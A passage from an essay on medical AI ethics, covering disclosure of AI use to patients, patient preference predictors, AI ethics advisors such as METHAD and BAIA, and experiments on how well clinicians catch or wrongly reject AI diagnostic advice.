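| Recommend a suitable treatment | Evidence of reliability | Trial results for women like the patient |
| Resolve the disagreement | Evidence of reliability and a list of inputs | Both track records, and whether the model had this morning's result |
| Help the patient choose | Reasons for this patient | The likely benefit, the side effects, the alternatives, and how uncertain the estimates are |
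| Find and correct faults in the model | An explanation of the model, as far as one is possible | Whether its prediction reflects patients who stopped treatment early |

The developer and the hospital should be mainly responsible for finding faults, since they have the time and the data to look for them. The oncologist can meet the other duties without a full explanation of the model, but does need good test results. If no suitable trial exists, the oncologist should treat the output as a prompt to look at the case again and should tell the patient that the model's advice is unproven.

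### Should the patient be told?

The oncologist mentioned the model without being asked. Informed consent ordinarily requires that patients learn a treatment's likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives before they agree to it. It is less clear that they are also entitled to know that software helped produce the advice.

The main argument for telling the patient that AI was used is that knowing could affect her decision. She might want to ask how often the model is right, correct an error in her record, or see another doctor. She might also feel deceived if she found out later, even if the advice was good.

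However, doctors don't normally list everything that shaped their opinion. They consult textbooks, colleagues and laboratory software, and patients rarely expect to hear about it. A notice about every tool could bury the important facts, and patients might sign it without reading, as they do with many forms. It could also frighten some patients into refusing a tool that is safer than the alternative. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can partly provide the explainability that patients' autonomy requires. That suggests telling patients how well the tool works is much more useful than just telling them "we use AI".

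The case for disclosure is stronger when the output matters more to the patient's care. If an endocrinologist would not have ordered a biopsy without the thyroid tool's flag, the patient should know that. The oncologist should also mention the model, since its output casts doubt on the treatment being offered. If software only set the order in which a radiologist read routine scans, a general notice would probably be enough.

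Some American states legally require disclosure, but their laws differ in what they cover. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic or hospital produces with generative AI. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages about scheduling and billing, and any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. It would not apply to the oncologist, who is speaking to the patient in person.

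Texas goes further with SB 1188, in force since September 2025, which requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026 and requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day they first provide that care, or as soon as reasonably possible afterwards in an emergency.

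California's exemption for reviewed messages makes sense only if the review is real. The Texas laws avoid this problem because they apply even when a doctor makes the final decision. But a doctor could comply by adding a line to an intake form, and the patient would not learn whether the tool affected her own care.

### Refusal and the second opinion

Disclosure is of limited use to a patient who cannot act on it. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They give three grounds: doctors help patients form and act on their own preferences, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and a patient may reasonably worry about what AI will do to healthcare and society. On the last ground, a patient could refuse even an accurate tool that would help her.

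A right to refuse AI has a precedent, because competent patients may already refuse treatment that would save their lives. Bjerring and Busch suggest that a right to withdraw could also excuse a doctor from following a superior model. But a right to refuse AI doesn't automatically create a right to an alternative. A woman who refused AI in the Swedish screening programme would need radiologists to read her mammogram without it, and a hospital that had cut its staff might have none to spare. Some systems are also hard to opt out of, since a program that ranks everyone in an emergency department by urgency affects each patient's wait.

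A right to a human second opinion would be easier to provide when a decision is serious and there is time. It protects the patient only if the second doctor judges independently. If both doctors use the same model and usually follow it, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and the patient will feel more certain for no good reason.

For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care* (2025), Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues held five focus groups in and around Ulm, Germany, in June and July 2024, with 30 people aged 65 or over. The groups discussed a system under development that would assess older surgical patients and recommend care. Some participants saw the AI as a second opinion alongside the doctor's. Others thought the doctor and the AI together gave a single first opinion, and feared that a true second opinion would disappear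 if every doctor used the same system.

The researchers identified three attitudes:

- Passive and trusting people wanted no part in decisions about using the system, saw no need for an explanation, and valued a right not to know.
- Proactive people wanted an explanation, a right to demand that doctors use the system, and access to it so that they could add missing data.
- Sceptical people, often drawing on past misdiagnoses, wanted a right to reject the system and to review its results. They doubted that anyone could really explain it.

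Participants also expected serious illness to change whom patients believe. One imagined an AI system predicting a good outcome while the doctor hesitated, and asked, "Whom do I trust in this case?" The woman considering chemotherapy has the opposite problem, because the model is more pessimistic about treatment than her oncologist. A frightened patient might side with the oncologist simply for offering more hope.

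Most participants did not want private companies to finance the system, because they feared that profit would influence its recommendations. Views did not differ much between the groups with more and less technical knowledge, so teaching people how AI works might not change many of their views.

The study can't show how common each attitude is, because it had only thirty volunteers, some of them recruited through mailing lists for older people interested in education. None of them had encountered the system as a patient. But their range of views is a problem for any uniform rule, because a detailed explanation would burden the trusting group and a brief notice would not satisfy the sceptics. A doctor could say that AI contributed to the advice and then ask how much more the patient wants to know.

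### Patients as partners

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes that patients do more than consent or refuse. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, it describes them as "fellow workers" who help interpret an output. Patients don't need medical expertise to do this, because their questions make the doctor explain the reasons for relying on a tool, which may counteract automation bias. The article cites research suggesting that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to justify a decision but don't know exactly what they will be asked.

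Patients also know things that aren't in their records. If an opioid risk score marks someone as a likely misuser, a doctor who treats the patient as a partner would ask about the prescriptions behind the score before refusing pain relief. In the chemotherapy case, the patient might ask whether the model assumes that she will finish the treatment. The oncologist may not know, but could then ask the hospital or the developer.

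The article answers the objection that this is too much to expect of sick people by separating two kinds of responsibility. A patient can take part in giving and weighing reasons without being to blame if the decision turns out badly. But taking part still requires effort, and someone who is in pain, confused or intimidated by doctors will ask fewer questions and so get less protection from a safeguard that relies on patients' questions.

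The article provides no trial evidence that patients' questions reduce errors. A hospital could test this fairly cheaply by giving half its patients a short list of questions before the appointment, such as "Did a computer program affect this advice?" and "What does it not know about me?" It could then compare how often the two groups' doctors corrected a wrong output.

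## Should AI advise on moral questions in patient care?

A list of questions doesn't help a patient who can no longer ask them. Suppose an elderly woman with advanced dementia develops cancer. Chemotherapy might shrink the tumour, but it would probably help her only a little and would make her remaining time much less comfortable. She can't weigh this herself and never wrote down what she would want. Her son wants her to have the treatment, but her daughter doesn't.

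Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe cases like hers as fairly common for a clinical ethicist. AI might help by predicting what she would have chosen or by recommending what the doctors should do. Both ideas are still experimental. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no preference predictor had reached real clinical use 18 years after the first proposal.

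### What would she have chosen?

A surrogate is someone, usually a close relative, who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. In many countries surrogates should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows what that is, they should choose whatever is best for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) with a moral claim (others should act on the answer). A tool that predicts patients' preferences could help only with the factual question.

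Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. Researchers test them by asking people who can still decide for themselves what they would want in imagined situations, then asking their relatives to guess the answers. A systematic review found that surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Both findings can be true because relatives can get many easy questions right by guessing what almost anyone would want. Whether this patient would want chemotherapy isn't an easy question, so neither her son nor her daughter has much reason to be confident.

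In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would ask many people about characteristics such as their age, religion, education and values, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the choices of similar people to estimate what a new patient would choose. If 70% of people like the woman with dementia refused chemotherapy in the survey, the model would estimate a 70% chance that she would have refused it too.

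In Earp and colleagues' personalised version, developers would further train a language model on the patient's emails, medical records, social media posts or questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would have wanted, how strongly, and how she would have wanted others to decide. The last prediction could matter most here, since she might have preferred to leave the decision to her daughter even if her daughter misjudged which treatment she wanted.

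### How accurate are the predictors?

The best evidence so far comes from Switzerland. For *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third added people's personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best was right about 70.6% of the time. (Starke and another member of the team had earlier published doubts about the personalised predictor.)

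The 70.6% accuracy should be judged against the share of people who gave the more common answer. If 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time without using any information about them. The comparison with partners is more useful, but it covers only resuscitation, which most people have at least heard of, while far fewer have thought about chemotherapy during advanced dementia.

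Language models have reached similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between treatments and had it predict the rest. It was right about 70% of the time in the main tests. In another test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, used 50 synthetic patients created from real people's choices about cancer care. The woman with dementia can't supply even five sample choices now, so someone would have had to collect them years ago.

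Supporters often cite a more striking figure of 85%, from a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched only 68%, though *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* describes the result as 85% accuracy. The survey covered social attitudes, not medical treatment.

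A team in Singapore, including some of the personalised predictor's inventors, is building a prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and the system. The developers produced this figure themselves, and if participants saw the system's answers before giving their own, agreement is weaker evidence than correct prediction would be.

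Nobody can directly check a prediction about a patient who will never regain capacity. Even patients who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life care preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues reply that this uncertainty also affects human surrogates, so the fair test is whether a predictor does better than surrogates do.

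It isn't clear what a patient preference predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues say it should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led her to choose something else. For example, a patient who is terrified of needles might refuse an injection she would otherwise want. The usual tests compare predictions with people's stated choices, so they would count a prediction of that refusal as correct, even though the predictor's designers think surrogates should ignore it.

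### Does a prediction respect her?

Some critics object that even an accurate prediction from group data fails to respect the individual. If 70% of similar women would refuse chemotherapy, 30% would not, and the calculation does not show which group this woman belongs to. Her own reasons play no part in the prediction. The personalised predictor is partly an answer to this objection.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the answer fails. If the woman once wrote an email about chemotherapy, her family can read it, with more context than a prediction would give them. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model can only produce a plausible guess based on what other people tend to want. This seems largely right. A relevant email may be hard to find among thousands, but a search tool could find it without making any prediction. Many small hints might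 together reveal a preference that no single message states, though this would need to be tested.

A prediction also leaves out the thinking that goes into a choice. People may change their minds as they think a decision through, which a model trained on their earlier statements would miss. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a different use of AI, a program that guides people through conversations about their values to help them work out what care they would want. They have to do this while they can still think and answer for themselves. Earp and colleagues like a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive, the document in which people record their wishes for future treatment, for the person to edit and approve. With such a directive, the woman with dementia could have made the choice herself.

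Group data may also preserve past injustice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A patient who refuses such an order because she fears the hospital will neglect her may not want every possible treatment, but a model given only her refusal can't distinguish that fear from a wish for treatment.

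Families may defer to a prediction simply because it looks objective, a form of automation bias. Earp and colleagues reply that using the predictor should be optional, and that surrogates already have to justify their views when doctors disagree. They add that a surprising prediction could help relatives notice when they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's. But making the predictor optional doesn't help much when relatives disagree with each other. If a daughter asks for a prediction and it supports her view, a son who disagrees will have to argue against it even if he didn't want one.

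Surrogates seem to support using predictors of patients' preferences as long as surrogates stay in charge. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported predictors, but many interviewees thought surrogates should determine how to make the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

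### METHAD

Even with a prediction of what the woman would have wanted, the doctors still have to decide what to do. In 2022, Lukas Meier and colleagues presented METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), a program for advising on such decisions, as a proof of concept. It represents three of the four principles (autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence) as variables in a "fuzzy cognitive map", a network in which each link has a weight showing how strongly one factor raises or lowers another. METHAD leaves out justice, so it would be a poor guide to whether a scarce treatment should go to someone else.

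A much simpler calculation shows how weighting principles works. Let *b*, *h* and *a* be the weights for benefit, harm and the patient's own preference:

score = (*b* × benefit) − (*h* × harm) + (*a* × preference)

A positive score favours chemotherapy. Suppose the benefit is 0.4 and the harm is 0.5. The preference is 0.5 if the son is right about what his mother would have wanted, and −0.5 if the daughter is right. If *b* and *a* are both 1, the scores are:

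| | *h* = 1 | *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The son is right | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| The daughter is right | −0.6 | −1.1 |

In the first column, the answer depends entirely on which relative is right, and the person entering the data has to decide that before the program can give advice. In the top row, doubling the weight for harm reverses the advice, but the numbers don't show whether harm deserves the extra weight.

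Byrnes and Robinson explain that developers train programs of this kind on written cases, each with a proposed treatment and a verdict that a group of ethicists agreed on. The program learns its weights by looking for a rule that reproduces the verdicts, and the developers then test the program on new cases.

A good result would show only that the program agrees with its experts, as with the software that counts plasma cells. It would not show that the experts were right or that patients and families would be better off. Training on agreed verdicts also favours cases on which ethicists can agree, while hospitals tend to ask for help with difficult ones. Whoever wrote each case had also already worked out which facts mattered, which is a large part of an ethicist's job.

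### BAIA

Dutta Roy (2025), in *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, complains that METHAD misses the details of a case and the family's side of the story. BAIA would combine the principles with casuistry, which compares a case with similar past cases, and narrative ethics, which examines how the people involved understand what is happening. It would work in four steps:

1. The ethics team collects the medical facts, the patient's preferences and the circumstances, and interviews relatives and staff.
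2. The system looks for a similar past case to learn from.
3. It draws up "mattering maps" of what is most important to the patient and family, and weighs the principles.
4. It works through what might happen under each option, then makes a recommendation.

BAIA could also consult other programs, including METHAD. Their agreement would not necessarily be independent confirmation, because they could all be relying on the same mistaken description of the patient.

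Dutta Roy applies BAIA on paper to two published cases. One concerns a 68-year-old man with multiple organ failure whose family wanted every possible treatment, and the other, conjoined twins, one of whom was unlikely to survive separation. Dutta Roy describes what the system would do in both cases but gives no recommendation from it. Dutta Roy claims that BAIA can reduce staff's moral distress and make decisions more consistent, but nobody had measured either effect. The next step was to test it on real cases.

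The interviews are probably the most useful part of the plan. They might reveal that the son promised his mother never to give up on her, while the daughter remembers how much their mother hated hospitals. An ethicist could learn this without any software, and the answers would give the siblings something better to discuss than a score.

### Can anyone question the advice?

Byrnes and Robinson's main objection is that moral advice needs reasons. They describe a 17-year-old with HIV who refused his medication. The danger to his health distressed the nurses, but so did the thought of forcing him to take it. An ethicist explained that forcing a patient to take a single life-saving dose can sometimes be right, but this boy would have needed forced treatment twice a day indefinitely, and the treatment could not work for long without his cooperation. The nurses could then explain the decision to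 his family and their own colleagues.

A program might have given the same advice and shown that it weighted autonomy above beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. The nurses would still not know why autonomy mattered more in this case.

Byrnes and Robinson don't think a language model could supply the reasons missing from another program's verdict. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can play golf, then searches online for a respectable medical reason. The reason he finds may be a good one, but it isn't why he made the recommendation. In the same way, a language model could defend the other program's verdict without revealing what produced it.

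They are right about that, but the nurses mainly need a good reason for what they do, and can judge a reason without knowing where it came from. If a language model had pointed out the difference between one forced dose and years of forced doses, the point would have been just as sound. But the nurses would be relying on the model's argument and would have little use for its verdict. This suggests such software should offer considerations on both sides for people to examine. It might still leave out an important consideration, and an omission is harder to notice than a bad argument.

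Byrnes and Robinson also raise a dilemma about the program's authority. If staff may ignore the program, they will probably follow it only when they already agree, so it adds nothing. If they must follow it, it makes the decision and nobody can stop its mistakes. Human ethicists also only advise, but they give reasons that staff have to answer, and they can ask about facts nobody thought to enter.

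The first half of the dilemma is overstated. Unexpected advice can make people reconsider, much as a diagnostic model's output can. But a hospital can't check an ethics program's past advice against biopsy results, as it can with a diagnostic model, so doctors can't tell how seriously to take the advice when they disagree with it.

### AI agents in ethics consultation

The editorial *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, *American Journal of Bioethics*, August 2026) predicts that hospitals looking for savings will push AI agents into ethicists' own work. An agent might summarise a patient's record, find the relevant laws and hospital policies, draft notes of a family meeting, or gather relatives' accounts. Later systems like BAIA might give an ethicist a second opinion, or help staff in hospitals that have no ethicist.

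Stroud and Sharp think bioethicists have been more sceptical of these tools than other health professionals. They want bioethicists to learn from fields such as radiology that adopted AI earlier, help develop and evaluate AI agents, and decide which uses are acceptable. They offer no evidence that the agents work well, and they ask whether a note-taking tool would capture subtle agreement and disagreement in a difficult conversation.

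If an agent finds an old note in which the woman with dementia talked about a friend's chemotherapy, the ethicist can open the note and check it. But if the agent writes in its summary of a family meeting that everyone agreed to stop treatment, when her son had only given up arguing, a doctor who wasn't there would have no easy way to know.

Hospitals without an ethicist might gain most from this software, but they would also have the fewest people able to spot bad advice. Byrnes and Robinson point out that hiring ethicists to check each recommendation would remove most of the savings, because the ethicists would have to review the cases. A small hospital could instead consult an ethicist elsewhere by video. That would probably cost more than a software licence, but the ethicist could ask the son and daughter about their mother and explain the advice to them.

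## Can clinicians catch an AI system's errors?

Unlike an ethics program's advice, a diagnosis can often be checked, for example against a biopsy, so researchers can test human oversight in controlled experiments. They give clinicians cases with known answers, include some wrong AI outputs, and count how often the clinicians accept them.

Clinicians catch some of the errors and miss many others. They also reject a good deal of correct advice, which can harm patients too.

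### Wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the test were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced and 45.5% among the most experienced, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

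Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more than half the time. The experiment compared their performance with wrong and correct suggestions, but they never rated mammograms without one, so it can't show how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done unaided. The system was also wrong three times in ten, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep one that inaccurate. Sánchez concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

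*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI errors mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians then scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

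The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

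A sceptic could reply that this is just the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives another patient's blood results will probably make a worse diagnosis too, without being biased towards laboratories.

The objection to the term "automation bias" is fair, because to show that the automation matters, researchers would need another group of doctors who got the same wrong suggestions from a colleague. But the objection does little to defend prior review, which relies on clinicians to protect patients by recognising wrong information. These doctors were trained to recognise such errors and had more than 12 minutes for each case, yet the errors still lowered their scores considerably.

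### A system that gets worse

A system may also start to fail after a hospital has come to trust it, perhaps because of a technical fault or a change in the hospital's patients. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether people would notice such a failure.

The researchers recruited 48 people in Germany, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heart sound recordings, saw each one displayed as a graph, and classified it as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered its own classification. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

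In fact, the researchers had edited the system's answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and the graph also came from different recordings, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the system's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it.

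Participants classified about 81% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58% of the last ten. One group answered before seeing the system's answer, and their initial answers were no less accurate on the later recordings, so the recordings hadn't become harder. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants (6 people) reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. The share rose to 37.5% (18 people) when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that waits for doctors to report faults unprompted.

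A simple calculation shows how visible the decline was. Suppose a listener is right about 80% of recordings without help, and the listener's errors are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right with probability *r*:

chance that they disagree = 0.8 × (1 − *r*) + 0.2 × *r*

| System's reliability | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
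| 0% | 8.0 |

It would be easy to miss the change from about three disagreements to four or five. Eight in ten ought to be obvious.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. In the group that answered first, confidence fell even though their answers were as good as before.

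At first, it was reasonable for listeners to assume that a disagreement with the system was their own error. A listener who is right 80% of the time and believes that the system is right 96% of the time should expect the system to be right in about 86% of their disagreements. The listeners' mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure as the disagreements piled up. A high advertised accuracy therefore makes a fault harder to find, because doctors can explain each disagreement as their own error.

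The researchers propose two standards for successful oversight: the clinician and the system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. When the system worked well and was right 90% of the time, participants using it scored 81%, so they missed the first standard. When it worked badly, they missed the second, because they would have done better without it. They still did better than the failing system alone, so they were catching some of its errors.

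Faults in real clinics would probably differ from the one in the experiment. The system there collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. A doctor in a clinic would have more information, but might use a system a few times a day while it got slightly worse over several months. Experience made no difference to the results, though only 11 of the participants were experienced physicians.

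### Rejecting good advice

A study of Barrett's oesophagus shows why telling doctors to trust AI less could backfire. In this condition, the lining of the lower gullet changes, and early cancers that are hard to see can develop there.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. Laboratory examination of tissue had established the right answers. The results cover 1,034 pairs of decisions:

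| Endoscopist without AI | System | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 86 | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

The second row shows automation bias. In 70 cases the endoscopist was right without AI and the system was wrong, and in 20 of them (29%) the endoscopist ended up wrong. The third row shows the opposite error. In 240 cases the endoscopist was wrong without AI and the system was right, but in 154 of them (64%) the endoscopist still ended up wrong.

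By these counts, the endoscopists were right 69% of the time without AI and 74% of the time with it. If they had always followed the system, they would have been right 85% of the time. A warning about automation bias might have prevented errors in some of the 20 cases, but it could easily have led endoscopists to reject the system's advice in some of the 86 cases where it corrected them.

Roser and colleagues attribute much of the problem to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. Some endoscopists told them that the system's output "did not feel right". But an endoscopist who looks where the system points and sees nothing unusual may reject its advice without being averse to algorithms, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

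The endoscopists did seem to respond to how steady the highlighting was. It was stable in 82% of the cases in which the system helped them correct a mistake, but in only 38% of those in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A display that marked flickering highlights as uncertain might therefore prevent some harmful changes. (The study used videos rather than live examinations, and only four of the endoscopists were experts in the condition, so its comparisons between experts and others are weak.)

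### Time pressure

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, a genetic test on the sample may miss a mutation that would have guided treatment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology specialists make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, the specialists had ten seconds per image for half the images. The study used a working AI system that made its own mistakes, which is more realistic than planting errors.

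AI reduced the average error in the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a specialist followed the system in moving from one side of 25% to the other. Although the system reduced the average error, these changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38 new ones on a question that affects treatment.

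Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI. This percentage understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 include estimates where the system was right or the specialist was initially wrong.

Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, since there were 19 with the time limit and 19 without. But they were further from the truth, by 27.8 percentage points on average compared with 19.4. The specialists also relied on the system more. Rosbach and colleagues measured this by how far a specialist moved from their first estimate towards the system's:

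reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Reliance is measured by how far a specialist moves from their first estimate toward the system's, from 0 for ignoring the system to 1 for adopting its estimate. If the specialist's first estimate is 20%, the system's is 40% and the specialist's final estimate is 35%, reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Average reliance rose slightly, from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. Specialists with more years of experience relied on the system less.

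Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to rule out a difference in how often harmful changes happen. A ten-second countdown also only crudely imitates a busy day, when a pathologist may be able to spend longer on one sample by spending less on the next.

### Explanations and warning lights

An explanation of a model's output might help a doctor spot an error. In 2023, a team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested this on 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with sudden breathing failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When images showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The images often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't recognize this as a sign that the model was wrong.

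The way a language model explains its advice seems to affect how accurately clinicians judge cases. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report, describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists made 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice, perhaps because a list looks thorough but gives them no reasoning to check.

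How well people catch an AI system's errors also depends on their medical knowledge. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of its own university's research, describes an experiment on skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants. Among laypeople, a language model's explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more than the doctors did.

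A warning takes a clinician less effort to use than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026 before peer review, Qazi and colleagues repeated their experiment with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer version of ChatGPT. They again planted errors in three of six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

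This is a promising result for an inexpensive remedy, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. A bigger doubt is that the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one and give it a green light. And when the lights do work, it is largely the other models that detect the error.

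### Hiding doubtful outputs

A system could also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Developers usually assume that a clinician who gets no output will decide as if the system didn't exist.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. They used records of real patients with sudden breathing failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or several of these at once. Each condition has its own treatment. The system gave a separate prediction for each, and in one group it replaced its wrong predictions with a message that it "defers to you". These were the results for the withheld predictions and their equivalents in the other groups:

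| | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but none of the extra missed treatment. For a patient with both heart failure and pneumonia, the system might give a high score for heart failure and defer on pneumonia, which would make the clinician less likely to prescribe antibiotics.

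Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why clinicians missed treatment more often when the AI system deferred. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Clinicians who had used decision support before showed almost no increase in missed treatment, so practice may help, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians.

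The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some errors and hide more of its correct predictions. The experiment therefore probably shows selective prediction at close to its best. A hospital could still reasonably use selective prediction where needless treatment is the greater danger, but breathing failure isn't such a case, because delayed antibiotics can be deadly.

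### Judging first

A clinician who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's output should be harder to sway. The Columbia researchers found some support for this, since both laypeople and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. Even doctors deferred particularly strongly when they saw the AI's explanation first.

Schlicker and colleagues expected the same result but didn't find it. Over the whole experiment, the group that classified each heart sound before seeing the system's answer did no better than the other group. These participants formed their own view and then abandoned it. On the last ten recordings they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65% for the other group.

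The findings may differ because the tasks did. People unsure of what they heard may give up their first answer as readily as they would have accepted someone else's, while a doctor who recognises a rash has more reason to keep theirs. With 24 people in each group, the heart-sound result could also be partly due to chance. In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist had already judged the nodule to be a cyst when the tool flagged it, so judging first did not remove the pressure to order a biopsy.

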